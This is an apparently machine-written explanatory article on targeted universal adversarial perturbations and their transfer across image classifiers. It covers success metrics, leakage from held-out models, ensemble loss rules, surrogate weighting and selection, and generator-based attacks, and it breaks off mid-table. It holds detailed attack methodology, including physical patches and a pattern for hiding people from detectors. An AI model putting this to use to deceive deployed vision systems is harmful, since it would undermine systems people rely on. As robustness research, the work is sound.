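# How targeted universal adversarial perturbations trained on several networks transfer to a model the attacker has never seen

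## What is a targeted universal perturbation, and when is a model really held out?

A targeted universal perturbation is a single pattern that, when applied to almost any image, makes an image classifier assign a label the attacker chose. It is a kind of adversarial perturbation, a change that an attacker computes and applies to an input to make a model give a wrong output. The pattern may be faint noise over the whole image or a visible patch. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and the classifier VGG-16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker of their patch on the table, VGG-16 gave "toaster" with 99% confidence.

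They had computed that sticker on several networks, including VGG-16. An attacker without a model's weights can compute the pattern on other models, whose weights are public, and then apply it to the secret one. Researchers call this transfer. How often it works depends on what counts as success and on how different the secret model is from the public ones.

### Label probabilities and the gradient

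An image classifier is a function with many numerical weights. It takes pixel values and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list, and its prediction is the label with the highest probability. Much of the research on transfer uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. Below, $p_f(y \mid x)$ is the probability that classifier $f$ gives to label $y$ on image $x$, and $k_f(x)$ is its prediction.

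A developer trains the classifier by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image. For a target label $t$, the attacker can take the loss $L(x,t) = -\log p_f(t \mid x)$ and compute its gradient with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry for every pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose a little. The attacker then moves every value a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the loss:

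$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,t)\big)$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Shifting each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the loss reduces it by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so many individually invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output. Networks are only roughly linear over short distances, so most attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Sandoval-Segura, 2022) describes both the one-step and the repeated versions.

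### Kinds of attack

The calculation above yields a per-image perturbation. Because the gradient depends on the picture, the attacker has to repeat the calculation for each one. For a universal perturbation, the attacker computes a single pattern once, over a set of training images, and can then apply it to new pictures without a gradient or access to any model. Brown and colleagues point out that one person could compute a patch and distribute it over the internet for others to print.

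An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose. On ImageNet, 999 labels count as success for an untargeted attack, but only one does for a targeted attack.

An attacker using faint noise may alter every pixel, but each change must stay within a perturbation budget, written $\|v\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $v$ is the perturbation. Budgets differ between studies, and a larger one makes an attack easier. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) allowed changes of up to 8, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 16. A patch replaces part of the image with pixels of any value, and only its area is limited.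 Brown and colleagues describe applying a patch as an operator that takes a patch, an image, a location and a transformation such as a rotation, and returns the image with the patch in place.

Attacks also differ in the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradient. A black-box attacker works without the weights. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks, classifies them mainly by whether the attacker can send inputs to the model and read the outputs before the final attempt. Query-based attacks use those outputs to improve the perturbation step by step. A zero-query transfer attack uses neither the weights nor any output of the model under attack. Suya and colleagues call the setting without queries the most challenging because the attacker gets no feedback.

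Universal perturbations can require queries to the target model. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) describes a universal attack that uses the labels the model returns. Universal attacks are easy to confuse with zero-query attacks because applying a finished perturbation takes no queries, even if computing it did.

In a transfer attack, the surrogates are the models the attacker has, and an ensemble is a set of surrogates attacked together. The victim is the model the attacker wants to fool. Experimenters usually cannot test on every possible victim, so they use a held-out model as a stand-in, which is a model they did not use to compute or select the perturbation.

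### The first universal perturbations

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) first showed that a single faint pattern could change a network's prediction on most natural images. The algorithm starts from an empty pattern and works through a set of training images. For each image whose prediction the current pattern does not yet change, it finds the smallest addition that would change the predicted label, adds it to the pattern, and shrinks the result if it exceeds the size limit. It makes several passes over the images and stops once the pattern changes the prediction on a large enough share of them.

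They applied the method to six ImageNet networks with a budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale and 10,000 training images, an average of ten per label. On 50,000 images that the algorithm had not used, the patterns changed between 78% and 94% of predictions. With only 500 training images, or one for every two labels, the pattern for GoogLeNet still changed more than 30% of predictions on new images.

These attacks were untargeted, meaning that the algorithm only had to change an image's label, not change it to a particular one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that most perturbed images received one of a few "dominant" labels, and suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. Nobody had chosen those labels in advance, so the experiment did not show whether an attacker could impose a specific label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) noted this limit in *Delving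 into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, and instead studied the transfer of chosen labels using perturbations made separately for each image.

### Fooling rate and target success rate

Two measures correspond to the two aims. For a perturbation $v$, a classifier $f$ and test images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the fooling rate is the share of images on which the prediction changes:

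$$\mathrm{FR}(v,f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[k_f(x_i+v) \neq k_f(x_i)\big]$$

The target success rate is the share on which the prediction is the attacker's label $t$:

$$\mathrm{TSR}(v,f,t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[k_f(x_i+v) = t\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. For a patch, the patched image replaces $x_i+v$. The invented example below applies one perturbation with the target "toaster" to ten images.

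| Image | Prediction without the perturbation | Prediction with it | Changed? | Target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tabby cat | quilt | yes | no |
| 2 | banana | toaster | yes | yes |
| 3 | fire engine | quilt | yes | no |
| 4 | violin | jigsaw puzzle | yes | no |
| 5 | golden retriever | quilt | yes | no |
| 6 | lighthouse | lighthouse | no | no |
| 7 | espresso | jigsaw puzzle | yes | no |
| 8 | school bus | quilt | yes | no |
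| 9 | umbrella | quilt | yes | no |
| 10 | acorn | jigsaw puzzle | yes | no |

The fooling rate is 90% and the target success rate is 10%. The perturbation disrupts the classifier but gives the attacker almost no control over it, because most of the images end up with one of two labels other than the target. Test images that the model already labels "toaster", the target, would count as successes even with a blank perturbation, so careful experimenters exclude them. The target success rate then cannot exceed the fooling rate, but a high fooling rate does not guarantee a high target success rate.

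Untargeted and targeted success rates can differ just as widely in real measurements. Wang and colleagues tested a basic ensemble attack with per-image perturbations on networks outside the ensemble. The untargeted version caused errors on 32.2% of images for the vision transformer ViT and 67.5% for another, Visformer. In their comparison of targeted attacks, the basic ensemble attack succeeded on 0.0% and 0.9% of images for the same two networks.

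Papers use different names and definitions for attack success. Liu and colleagues call the target success rate the "matching rate". For untargeted attacks, they report the victim's remaining accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Li and colleagues also report accuracy. Wang and colleagues define attack success as the share of images on which the prediction differs from the true label, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare the prediction with the model's prediction on the unperturbed image. These two definitions agree if the test set contains only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Otherwise, Wang and colleagues' measure also counts mistakes that the model would have made anyway.

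### Unseen images and unseen models

To be useful against a secret model, a universal perturbation has to work on images outside its training set and on a network outside the ensemble. The 2016 experiments measured both kinds of generalisation, with very different results, given below as fooling rates.

| Network used to compute the pattern | Same network, training images | Same network, new images | Five other networks, new images |
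|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

The share of images whose label changed fell by at most about two percentage points when the patterns were applied to new images. On a new network, it fell by at least 33 points for the ResNet-152 pattern and by 4 to 24 points for the VGG-19 pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called the patterns "doubly universal", but only "to some extent", and the larger drops on new networks are why that qualification is needed. These figures count any change of label, so they would not by themselves support a claim about targeted attacks.

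Testing a perturbation on new images provides little evidence that it will work on new models, because the network stays the same. The perturbation may exploit a peculiarity of that network's weights, which is present for every image, including the 50,000 in the test set. Conversely, a perturbation computed for a single image can fool several networks on that image but have no effect on the next one.

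Testing on new images also differs statistically from testing on new models. The standard error is about 0.2 percentage points for a fooling rate near 80% measured on fifty thousand images drawn from the same source as the training images. Five other networks don't allow a similar estimate for unseen models, because they are few, their designers borrowed from one another, and nobody drew them at random from the models an attacker might face. Their average fooling rate describes only those five networks, and applying it to a sixth requires an argument about how similar the sixth is to them.

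### Degrees of being held out

Models that experimenters call "held-out" vary widely in how much they share with the surrogates. The table orders the common cases by this overlap.

| Held-out model | Architecture | Training images | Label set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, new random seed | same | same | same |
| Another architecture | different | same | same |
| Other training data | same or different | different | same |
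| Another label set | same or different | different | different |
| Unknown commercial system | unknown | unknown | often unknown |

The held-out model most similar to one of the attacker's is the same architecture trained again from different random starting weights. The transfer experiments in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) use models like this, though with some variation in layer size. Such a model counts as held out because its weights differ, but the two networks may have much in common. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the directions in which two networks are vulnerable begin to align unexpectedly early in training, and that the effect is clearest when the networks have similar training settings.

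Most published tests are at the next degree, where the held-out model has a different architecture but the same training data. Brown and colleagues, for example, computed a patch on four ImageNet networks and tested it on a fifth that they had not accessed during training. Within this degree, some architectures differ much more than others. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, argue that tests confined to convolutional networks, the older family of image models, overestimate transfer because these networks share architectural biases. On a broader range of models, they found no single adversarial example that worked on all the popular ones. However, Liu and colleagues found that untargeted perturbations from one ResNet did not necessarily transfer better to another ResNet than perturbations from VGG-16 did, so family names are an imperfect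 guide to transfer.

Most studies take for granted that the attacker's models and the victim share training data. Li and colleagues state that recent transfer methods, with few exceptions, assume the attacker either can use the victim's training data or has a surrogate trained on the same dataset. Suya and colleagues also report in their review that complete data overlap is the most explored setting for attacks without queries. They found no attack designed for an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the victim's, which they consider perhaps the most relevant case in practice.

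Some adversarial examples still transfer between networks trained on different data. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a relatively large fraction of adversarial examples also fooled networks trained from scratch on a disjoint training set, although Liu and colleagues note that it tested transfer only on MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) kept the architecture constant and varied the data and classes. It found that losing shared data could significantly reduce the attack's success, but the size of the reduction did not follow the amount of overlap as expected.

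That result is a reason to read the table as ranking cases by shared information, not by difficulty. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey from the same period as Brown's patch, ranks the cases differently. It treats transfer to the same architecture trained on other data as the easiest, then transfer to other architectures on the same task, then transfer to other tasks. Which change reduces transfer more will depend on how much the data and the architectures differ.

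If the victim model uses a different label set from the surrogate, the attacker's target class may not exist in it. A victim with no "toaster" label, for example, can never classify an image as "toaster", so the target success rate for that class must be zero. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, studied surrogates and victims with no labels in common. They built a table of correspondences between the two label sets, then attacked the surrogate using classes closely related to the label they wanted from the victim. They report that targeted transfer is possible in this setting. But the attacker needs to know which surrogate classes correspond to the desired label, and that is information about the victim.

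An unknown commercial system combines all of these changes. Liu and colleagues tested their images on Clarifai.com, a classification service whose model and training data they did not know and whose labels differed considerably from ImageNet's. Such a service may also resize or crop images before they reach the network. For one simple untargeted attack, Li and colleagues found that restoring the victims' normal pre-processing raised average accuracy under attack from 86.16% to 87.79%. The effect was small for this attack, but it shows that feeding images directly into a network makes the attack look slightly stronger than it is.

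### Leakage from the held-out model

A model can be absent from the ensemble and still influence the perturbation. Suppose an experimenter computes 20 candidate patterns with different step sizes and random seeds, measures each on the held-out model, and reports the best. The experimenter did not use that model's weights to compute the patterns, but did use its outputs to choose among them. If each measurement used 100 images, the choice required 2,000 queries. This is no longer a zero-query attack, and an attacker without access to that model could not have made the same choice.

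The reported number also becomes too high, for two reasons. The first is chance. If all 20 patterns have a true target success rate of 20%, a measurement on 100 images has a standard error of 4 points, and the best of the 20 will score about 27% on average. A second test on fresh images would reveal this error. The second reason is that some patterns really do work better on the held-out model than on other models. Their advantage would persist on fresh images, and only a test on another model that had no part in the choice would show that it does not carry over.

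The same leak can enter through any choice the experimenter makes after seeing the held-out scores, such as when to stop the optimisation, which surrogates to put in the ensemble, how large to make a patch, or, in a targeted attack, which label to target. If the held-out model has dominant labels like those Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed, an experimenter who tries many targets and reports the successful ones may be measuring the model's existing bias toward those labels.

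The remedy is to separate models into three groups, just as data is usually split into training, validation and test sets. The attacker computes perturbations on the surrogates, chooses settings by their effect on validation models, and runs the final version once on test models. Li and colleagues followed a similar procedure for untargeted, per-image attacks. They tuned settings on ten networks, using 500 images distinct from the test images, and then evaluated the attacks on 15 additional victims. The two best attacks had reduced average accuracy on the validation models to 18.61% and 18.81%. Most of the conclusions held on the additional victims, but the attack that had been second came first.

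## How is one perturbation trained against several networks at once?

To make one pattern produce the label "toaster" on many images and in many networks, an attacker needs a single number that an optimiser can lower. The usual choice is an average loss. The attacker computes the loss for the target label on each training image, in each surrogate, under random changes to the pattern's position or angle, and averages the results:

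$$\min_{\delta \in C}\ \frac{1}{MJ}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[-\log p_m\big(t \mid x_j \oplus a(\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $M$ is the number of surrogates, $J$ is the number of training images, and $p_m(t \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that surrogate $m$ gives to the target label $t$. The transformation $a$, such as a rotation, is drawn at random from a set $\mathcal{T}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. $\oplus$ applies the perturbation to the image, and $C$ is the set of perturbations the attacker allows. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) used this objective to produce ten ready-made patches for testing classifiers. They summed the losses instead of averaging them, which leaves the best patch unchanged.

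The formula describes a per-image attack on an ensemble if there is only one training image, and a universal perturbation for a single network if there is only one surrogate.

### The patch operator and expectation over transformation

For faint noise, $\oplus$ is ordinary addition. For a patch, Pintor and colleagues define it with a mask $\mu$, an array of the same size as the image that holds ones where the patch goes and zeros elsewhere:

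$$x \oplus \delta = (1-\mu)\odot x + \mu \odot \delta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If a background pixel is 200 and the patch is 30 at that point, the result is 30 inside the mask and 200 outside it. The gradient with respect to the patch is zero wherever the mask is zero, so the optimiser can change only the patch.

A patch tuned for one exact position may stop working when it moves or turns. Brown and colleagues therefore adapted expectation over transformation, a method Athalye and colleagues had developed for printed 3D objects. The attacker minimises the average loss over random positions, rotations and sizes. There are too many possible placements to compute this average exactly, so the attacker draws a few at each step and averages their gradients, which gives a noisy estimate that is correct on average. Moving and rotating are differentiable operations,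 so the attacker can trace the gradient back from the pixels of the finished image to those of the untransformed patch.

The set $\mathcal{T}$ determines which conditions the patch learns to tolerate. Pintor and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and shifts of up to 68 pixels from the centre, and kept the patch at 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image. Brown and colleagues also varied the size. Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) designed the T-shirt pattern in *DOEPatch* to hide its wearer from object detectors, models that locate things in an image. They added changes of lighting, blur that increases with distance, and distortions that imitate folds in cloth.

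Random transformations can also weaken an attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, describes an entry that came second in both attack tracks. The entry used faint noise computed separately for each image, and its author tried applying random changes of perspective to the whole perturbed image. For targeted attacks, this severely reduced success even on the networks used to compute the noise. The images usually received a wrong label other than the target, so the author left the transformations out. A patch may tolerate such transformations more easily because its pixel values are unrestricted. A printed patch also has to tolerate them because the attacker cannot control the camera's angle, whereas someone who adds noise to a digital file can line it up exactly.

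### One update step

A single step of the optimisation goes as follows.

1. The attacker draws a batch of training images. Pintor and colleagues left out images of the target class.
2. For each image, the attacker draws a transformation and inserts the transformed patch. With faint noise, the attacker adds the current pattern and clips the result to valid pixel values.
3. Every surrogate processes every image, and the attacker computes the loss for the target label. If the surrogates expect different input sizes, a resizing operation in front of each one solves the problem, since gradients can pass through it.
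4. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in a network, gives the gradient of each loss with respect to the pattern. The attacker averages these gradients into one, $g$.
5. The attacker moves the pattern a small distance against the gradient, $\delta \leftarrow \delta - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Many attacks on faint noise use only the sign of each entry of $g$.
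6. The attacker projects the pattern back into the allowed set $C$. With a budget of 16, a value that has reached 16.7 becomes 16. The values of a patch only have to be valid colours.

The attacker then repeats the step with new random draws. Pintor and colleagues used three surrogates (AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet) and 20 images from different classes. They added up the gradients over all images and networks before each update, and ran 5,000 passes over the images. One patch therefore took 300,000 gradient computations (5,000 passes × 20 images × 3 networks).

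Many attacks add momentum to step 5, which means that the pattern moves along a running sum of past gradients instead of the latest one. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, used the rule

$$g_{s+1} = \mu_0\, g_s + \frac{\nabla L_s}{\|\nabla L_s\|_1}$$

where $L_s$ is the loss at step $s$ and $\mu_0$ controls how much of the past to keep. Dividing by the gradient's size prevents one unusually steep step from dominating the sum. They argue that an attack without momentum easily settles in a spot that is peculiar to the surrogates. In one of their tests, they computed untargeted per-image perturbations on three networks and tried them on a fourth, Inception v3. Momentum raised the share of errors there from 72.1% to 87.9%.

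### Averaging probabilities, losses or logits

Step 4 averages the losses of the surrogates, but an attacker can also combine the networks earlier in the calculation. A classifier first computes logits, which are unrestricted scores, one for each label. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, from which the attacker computes the loss. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities before taking the logarithm, whereas Pintor and colleagues took the logarithm for each network first:

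$$L_{\text{prob}} = -\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\Big), \qquad L_{\text{loss}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p_m$$

Later papers do not always distinguish averaging losses from averaging probabilities. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, credit Liu and colleagues with averaging losses. But Liu and colleagues' formula averages probabilities, as *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021) also describes it.

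The difference matters when one network gives the target label a much lower probability than the others do. Suppose three surrogates give it probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, and a change to the perturbation would raise the third to 0.01.

| Rule | Loss when the third is 0.001 | Loss when the third is 0.01 | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Average the losses | 2.37 | 1.61 | 0.77 |

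The third network is now ten times as likely to give the attacker's label. This greatly lowers the average loss across the networks but barely raises the average probability of that label.

The gradient shows the same imbalance. Differentiating the loss on averaged probabilities gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{prob}} = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{p_m}{\sum_k p_k}\,\nabla \log p_m$$

so each network's weight is proportional to the probability it already gives the target. In the example, the two fooled networks each have a weight of 49.97% and the resisting network has 0.06%. Averaging the losses gives each of them a third. The size of $\nabla \log p_m$ matters as well. Raising the target's logit by a small amount raises $\log p_m$ by $1-p_m$ times that amount, which is a factor of 0.1 for the fooled networks and 0.999 for the resisting one. Per unit of logit, then, the resisting network has about ten times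 the influence of a fooled network when the attacker averages losses, and about one ninetieth when the attacker averages probabilities.

A low average loss also limits the loss on each surrogate. If the average over three networks is 0.5, no single loss can exceed 1.5, so each network gives the target a probability of at least 0.22. If the loss is instead computed from the averaged probabilities, target probabilities of 0.91, 0.91 and 0 also give a loss of 0.5, so the loss can be low even when the perturbation fails on one network.

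Liu and colleagues saw signs of this in their targeted, per-image attacks. Some images did not get the target label even from networks in the ensemble, and the researchers remarked that their objective does not directly push any individual network towards that label. When GoogLeNet was in the ensemble, it gave the target label on 63% to 77% of images, compared with 97% to 99% for VGG-16. However, the weights in the formula may not describe their program exactly. At each iteration, they computed a separate update for each network with Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients by their recent size, and added the updates together. Rescaling would have restored some influence to a network with small gradients.

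*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* describes a comparison of the two rules by the team that came third in the targeted track of the NIPS contest. Averaging the losses gave more successful targeted attacks than averaging the probabilities for the same number of iterations. The team pointed out that, by Jensen's inequality, the average loss is never smaller than the loss on the averaged probabilities, so lowering the first also lowers an upper bound on the second. They also argued that taking the logarithm separately for each network makes the optimisation easier.

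Dong and colleagues found the opposite order for untargeted per-image attacks. They held out each of four networks in turn, computed perturbations on the other three, and tested them on the held-out network. The table gives the percentage of images that the held-out network misclassified when the attack used momentum.

| Held-out network | Averaged logits | Averaged probabilities | Averaged losses |
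|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 87.9 | 83.3 | 81.9 |
| Inception v4 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 70.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

Across these tests and eight others without momentum, averaging the losses came last in 11 of 12 cases. The ranking may have reversed because these attacks were untargeted. An untargeted attacker wants to lower the probability of the correct label, so the network that resists is the one where that probability is still high. If the attacker averages probabilities, the same formula gives that network most of the weight. Averaging losses instead lets a network that is already badly wrong keep increasing the total by becoming even more wrong. Dong and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits both sets of results and is a reason not to assume that their ranking holds for targeted attacks.

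Averaged logits did best in all their comparisons. The attacker averages the networks' scores for each label, and only then applies softmax and takes the logarithm. This loss depends on both the target probabilities and how each network divides the rest of its probability among the other labels. In a simplified case with only two labels, the loss for the example above falls from 1.20 to 0.73, so the rule does respond to the resisting network. But very high confidence in one network can make up for failure in another. If the two easy networks raised the target's score to 10 points above the alternative, the averaged logits would give the target a probability of almost 99%, even with the third network still at 0.001. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) still averages logits because the method is simple and effective.

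### Changing the weights on the surrogates

All three rules can give some surrogates more weight than others. Dong and colleagues set the weights by hand for the NIPS contest. Their untargeted entry attacked eight networks and gave one of them a quarter as much weight as each of the others.

An attacker can also adjust each network's weight in the average during the optimisation. The team that compared the averaging rules found that some networks, especially those with adversarial training, needed far more iterations than others. So they dropped a network from the average whenever its loss was already small, which left more computation for the others. A dropped network's loss can rise again as the pattern changes, so they checked at each step whether to include it.

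Tan and colleagues treat the weights as an opponent in a game:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m L_m(\delta), \qquad w_m \ge 0,\quad \sum_{m} w_m = 1$$

The inner step shifts weight towards the detectors that the patch has fooled least, and the outer step changes the patch to lower the resulting loss. The quantity in the sum, called an energy, is built from the detectors' confidence that a person is present. The method was designed to make people undetectable, so imposing a chosen label would require a different loss. The formula can also hinder a targeted attack because the inner step, taken to its limit, puts all the weight on the network with the highest loss. If no pattern within the budget can fool that network, the optimisation is wasted on it and gains little on the others, even though the victim may resemble one of them. Changing the weights in small steps reduces this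 risk.

Another method, AdaEA, weights each surrogate's output by how much it contributes to the attack, and filters the update to reduce disagreement between the networks. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, warns that two of AdaEA's settings depend strongly on which surrogates the attacker uses. Tuning them on the victim model would leak information about it, so it would no longer count as held out.

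### Looking for a weakness the networks share

Chen and colleagues argue that a low average loss on the surrogates is not enough, because the attacker has only a few of them. They ask which other properties of a perturbed image would keep the loss low on an unseen network. Let $x$ be the perturbed image, and let $o_i$ be the nearest image to it at which network $i$'s loss reaches a local minimum. Around that point, they approximate the expected loss as

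$$\mathbb{E}_i\Big[L_i(o_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-o_i)^{\top} H_i\,(x-o_i)\Big]$$

where the average is over all the networks the attacker might face, and $H_i$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves. The second term is small if the loss is flat around $x$ and if $x$ lies close to the minima of the different networks. Chen and colleagues call an image with both properties a common weakness. Flatness helps because an unseen network's loss may have its minimum in a slightly different place. If the surrogates' valley is wide, a small shift changes the loss little, but in a narrow valley the same shift can undo the attack.

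Their Common Weakness Attack pursues both properties in each update:

1. It takes a small step in the direction that raises the combined loss of the surrogates. Computing the next gradients from this worse position favours flat regions, where such a step does little harm.
2. From there it goes through the surrogates one after another, and takes a small step that lowers each network's loss.
3. It uses the total movement from the original position as the direction of the actual update, adds momentum, and clips the result to the budget.

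Going through the networks in turn does more than averaging their gradients. Take two networks with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ and a small step $\beta$. After a step on the first network, the second network's gradient is approximately $g_2 - \beta H_2 g_1$. Averaged over both possible orders, the total movement is

$$-\beta(g_1+g_2) + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2)$$

The first term is what an ordinary average would give, apart from its scale. The second term moves the image towards places where the two networks' gradients point in similar directions, so that one change helps against both. Chen and colleagues normalise each gradient so that the method favours agreement in direction rather than large gradients.

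They tested untargeted per-image attacks with six surrogates on 31 other classifiers and defences. Each update takes about twice as much computation as in the ordinary momentum attack, but their method still performed better with half as many updates. They also trained a universal patch on two object detectors. Average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, fell to 9.85 over eight detectors, including the two surrogates, compared with 31.48 for a patch trained on the average loss. On the six held-out detectors alone, the averages are 12.4 and 37.4, so most of the advantage remains.

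None of these experiments used a universal perturbation to impose a chosen label, and part of the theory may apply less well to that task. Chen and colleagues set aside the first term, $L_i(o_i)$, because they take local minima in neural networks to be nearly as good as the global one. The results they cite concern training a network's weights. A single perturbation with a tight size limit has far less freedom, and for some networks there may be no perturbation within that limit that produces the attacker's label on most images. The first term would then remain high even if the loss landscape around $o_i$ were flat.

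### Choosing a few surrogates at each step

Each update takes more computation as the number of surrogates grows, so an attacker with dozens of public models may not want to use all of them every time. The attacker can instead attack one network per step and switch networks between steps, which *BlackboxBench* calls a longitudinal ensemble. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) tested this approach in attacks on four known networks, choosing one at random at each step. With enough iterations, using the average loss of all four was only slightly better.

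*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) selects surrogates from pools of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP models. A CLIP model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into vectors, and training makes the vectors of a matching picture and caption similar. CLIP has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker chooses a text as the target and trains one perturbation to make the vectors of many images similar to that text's vector. Different CLIP models produce vectors of different lengths, which cannot be averaged directly. Each model's similarity score is a single number, so Huang and colleagues average the losses computed from these scores instead.

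At each step, their method gives every model $i$ in the pool a score and uses the $k$ models with the highest scores:

$$\text{score}_i = R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

$R_i$ is a running average of how strongly the model has resisted the perturbation, $n_i$ is the number of times the method has chosen that model, and $n$ is the total number of choices so far. The rule comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. The first term favours models that are hard to fool, and the second favours models that the method has rarely tried, whose $R_i$ may be out of date because the perturbation has changed since.

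Suppose the method has made 1,000 choices. It chose model A 100 times, and A has a resistance of 0.8 and a bonus of 0.37, for a score of 1.17. It chose model B 20 times, and B has a resistance of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.83, for a score of 1.33, so the method chooses B next. If B is easy to fool, its running average falls and its bonus shrinks as the method keeps choosing it, until the method returns to A.

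For an untargeted attack, resistance is the similarity between the vectors of the original and perturbed images, which the attacker wants to lower. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a high similarity to the chosen text, so a high value means success. Huang and colleagues intend the rule to give fooled models lower priority in both types of attack, but they describe the loss value as the reward for both. For a targeted attack, the rule works as intended only if the sign of the reward is reversed.

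In untargeted attacks with the pool of 16 models, choosing models at random gave an average success rate of 66.9%, and the scoring rule gave 69.2%. A perturbation trained on a single fixed model reached 48.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a varied pool, and the scores added a little over two points. Computation took 0.3 days on a graphics processor with one model per step, compared with 8.0 days with all 16. The scoring rule chose mostly vision transformers, which were harder to fool than convolutional networks.

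### Training a generator instead of a pattern

All the methods so far adjust the pixels of the perturbation directly. An attacker can instead train a second neural network, called a generator, to produce perturbations. The optimiser then changes the generator's weights $\theta$, and the perturbed image is

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\big(x + G_\theta(x)\big)$$

where $G_\theta(x)$ is the generator's output for image $x$. The attacker can train it against several surrogates with the same kind of combined loss. One team in the NIPS contest trained a generator on eight classifiers for untargeted attacks and came fourth. It produced 13 perturbations for each image, one for each budget that the contest might set.

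The generator reuses what it learned from the training images, but it takes the image as input and its noise can differ from image to image, so its output is a per-image perturbation. The attacker has to run it on every new image, which a stored universal perturbation does not require, and the contest team's version also needed the gradient of a public classifier as input. Such a generator is of no use for a printed sticker, which cannot change with the scene. If a generator takes random numbers instead of the image, its output does not depend on the image, so the attacker can save any one output as a universal perturbation.

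The two approaches can still lead to similar patterns. The team's generator removed fine textures from the images and added shapes like jigsaw pieces. Classifiers then often labeled the images "jigsaw puzzle", although the team had not targeted that label.

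## Why does a chosen label rarely transfer from one network, and why do several help?

In 2016, Liu and colleagues measured how often a perturbation that produces a chosen label on one ImageNet network produces the same label on another. They made a separate perturbation for each image, so their results cover transfer between networks but not between images. The five public networks they used were VGG-16, GoogLeNet, and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. They took 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly and, for each, picked by hand a target label far in meaning from the true one. For example, the target for a photograph of a viaduct was "window screen".

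They made each perturbation by running 100 steps of the Adam optimiser on the loss for the target label. They controlled the size of the change through the step size, with no hard limit on any pixel, and reported it as the root mean square change per pixel value on the 0–255 scale.

### One surrogate against four

With a single surrogate, the attack nearly always worked on the surrogate but almost never on other networks. Liu and colleagues then held out each network in turn and attacked the other four together. The table gives the target success rate on the held-out network. For single surrogates, it shows the rate for the best of the four.

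| Held-out network | Best single surrogate, distortion about 23 | Best single surrogate, distortion about 31 | Other four together, distortion about 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 5% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
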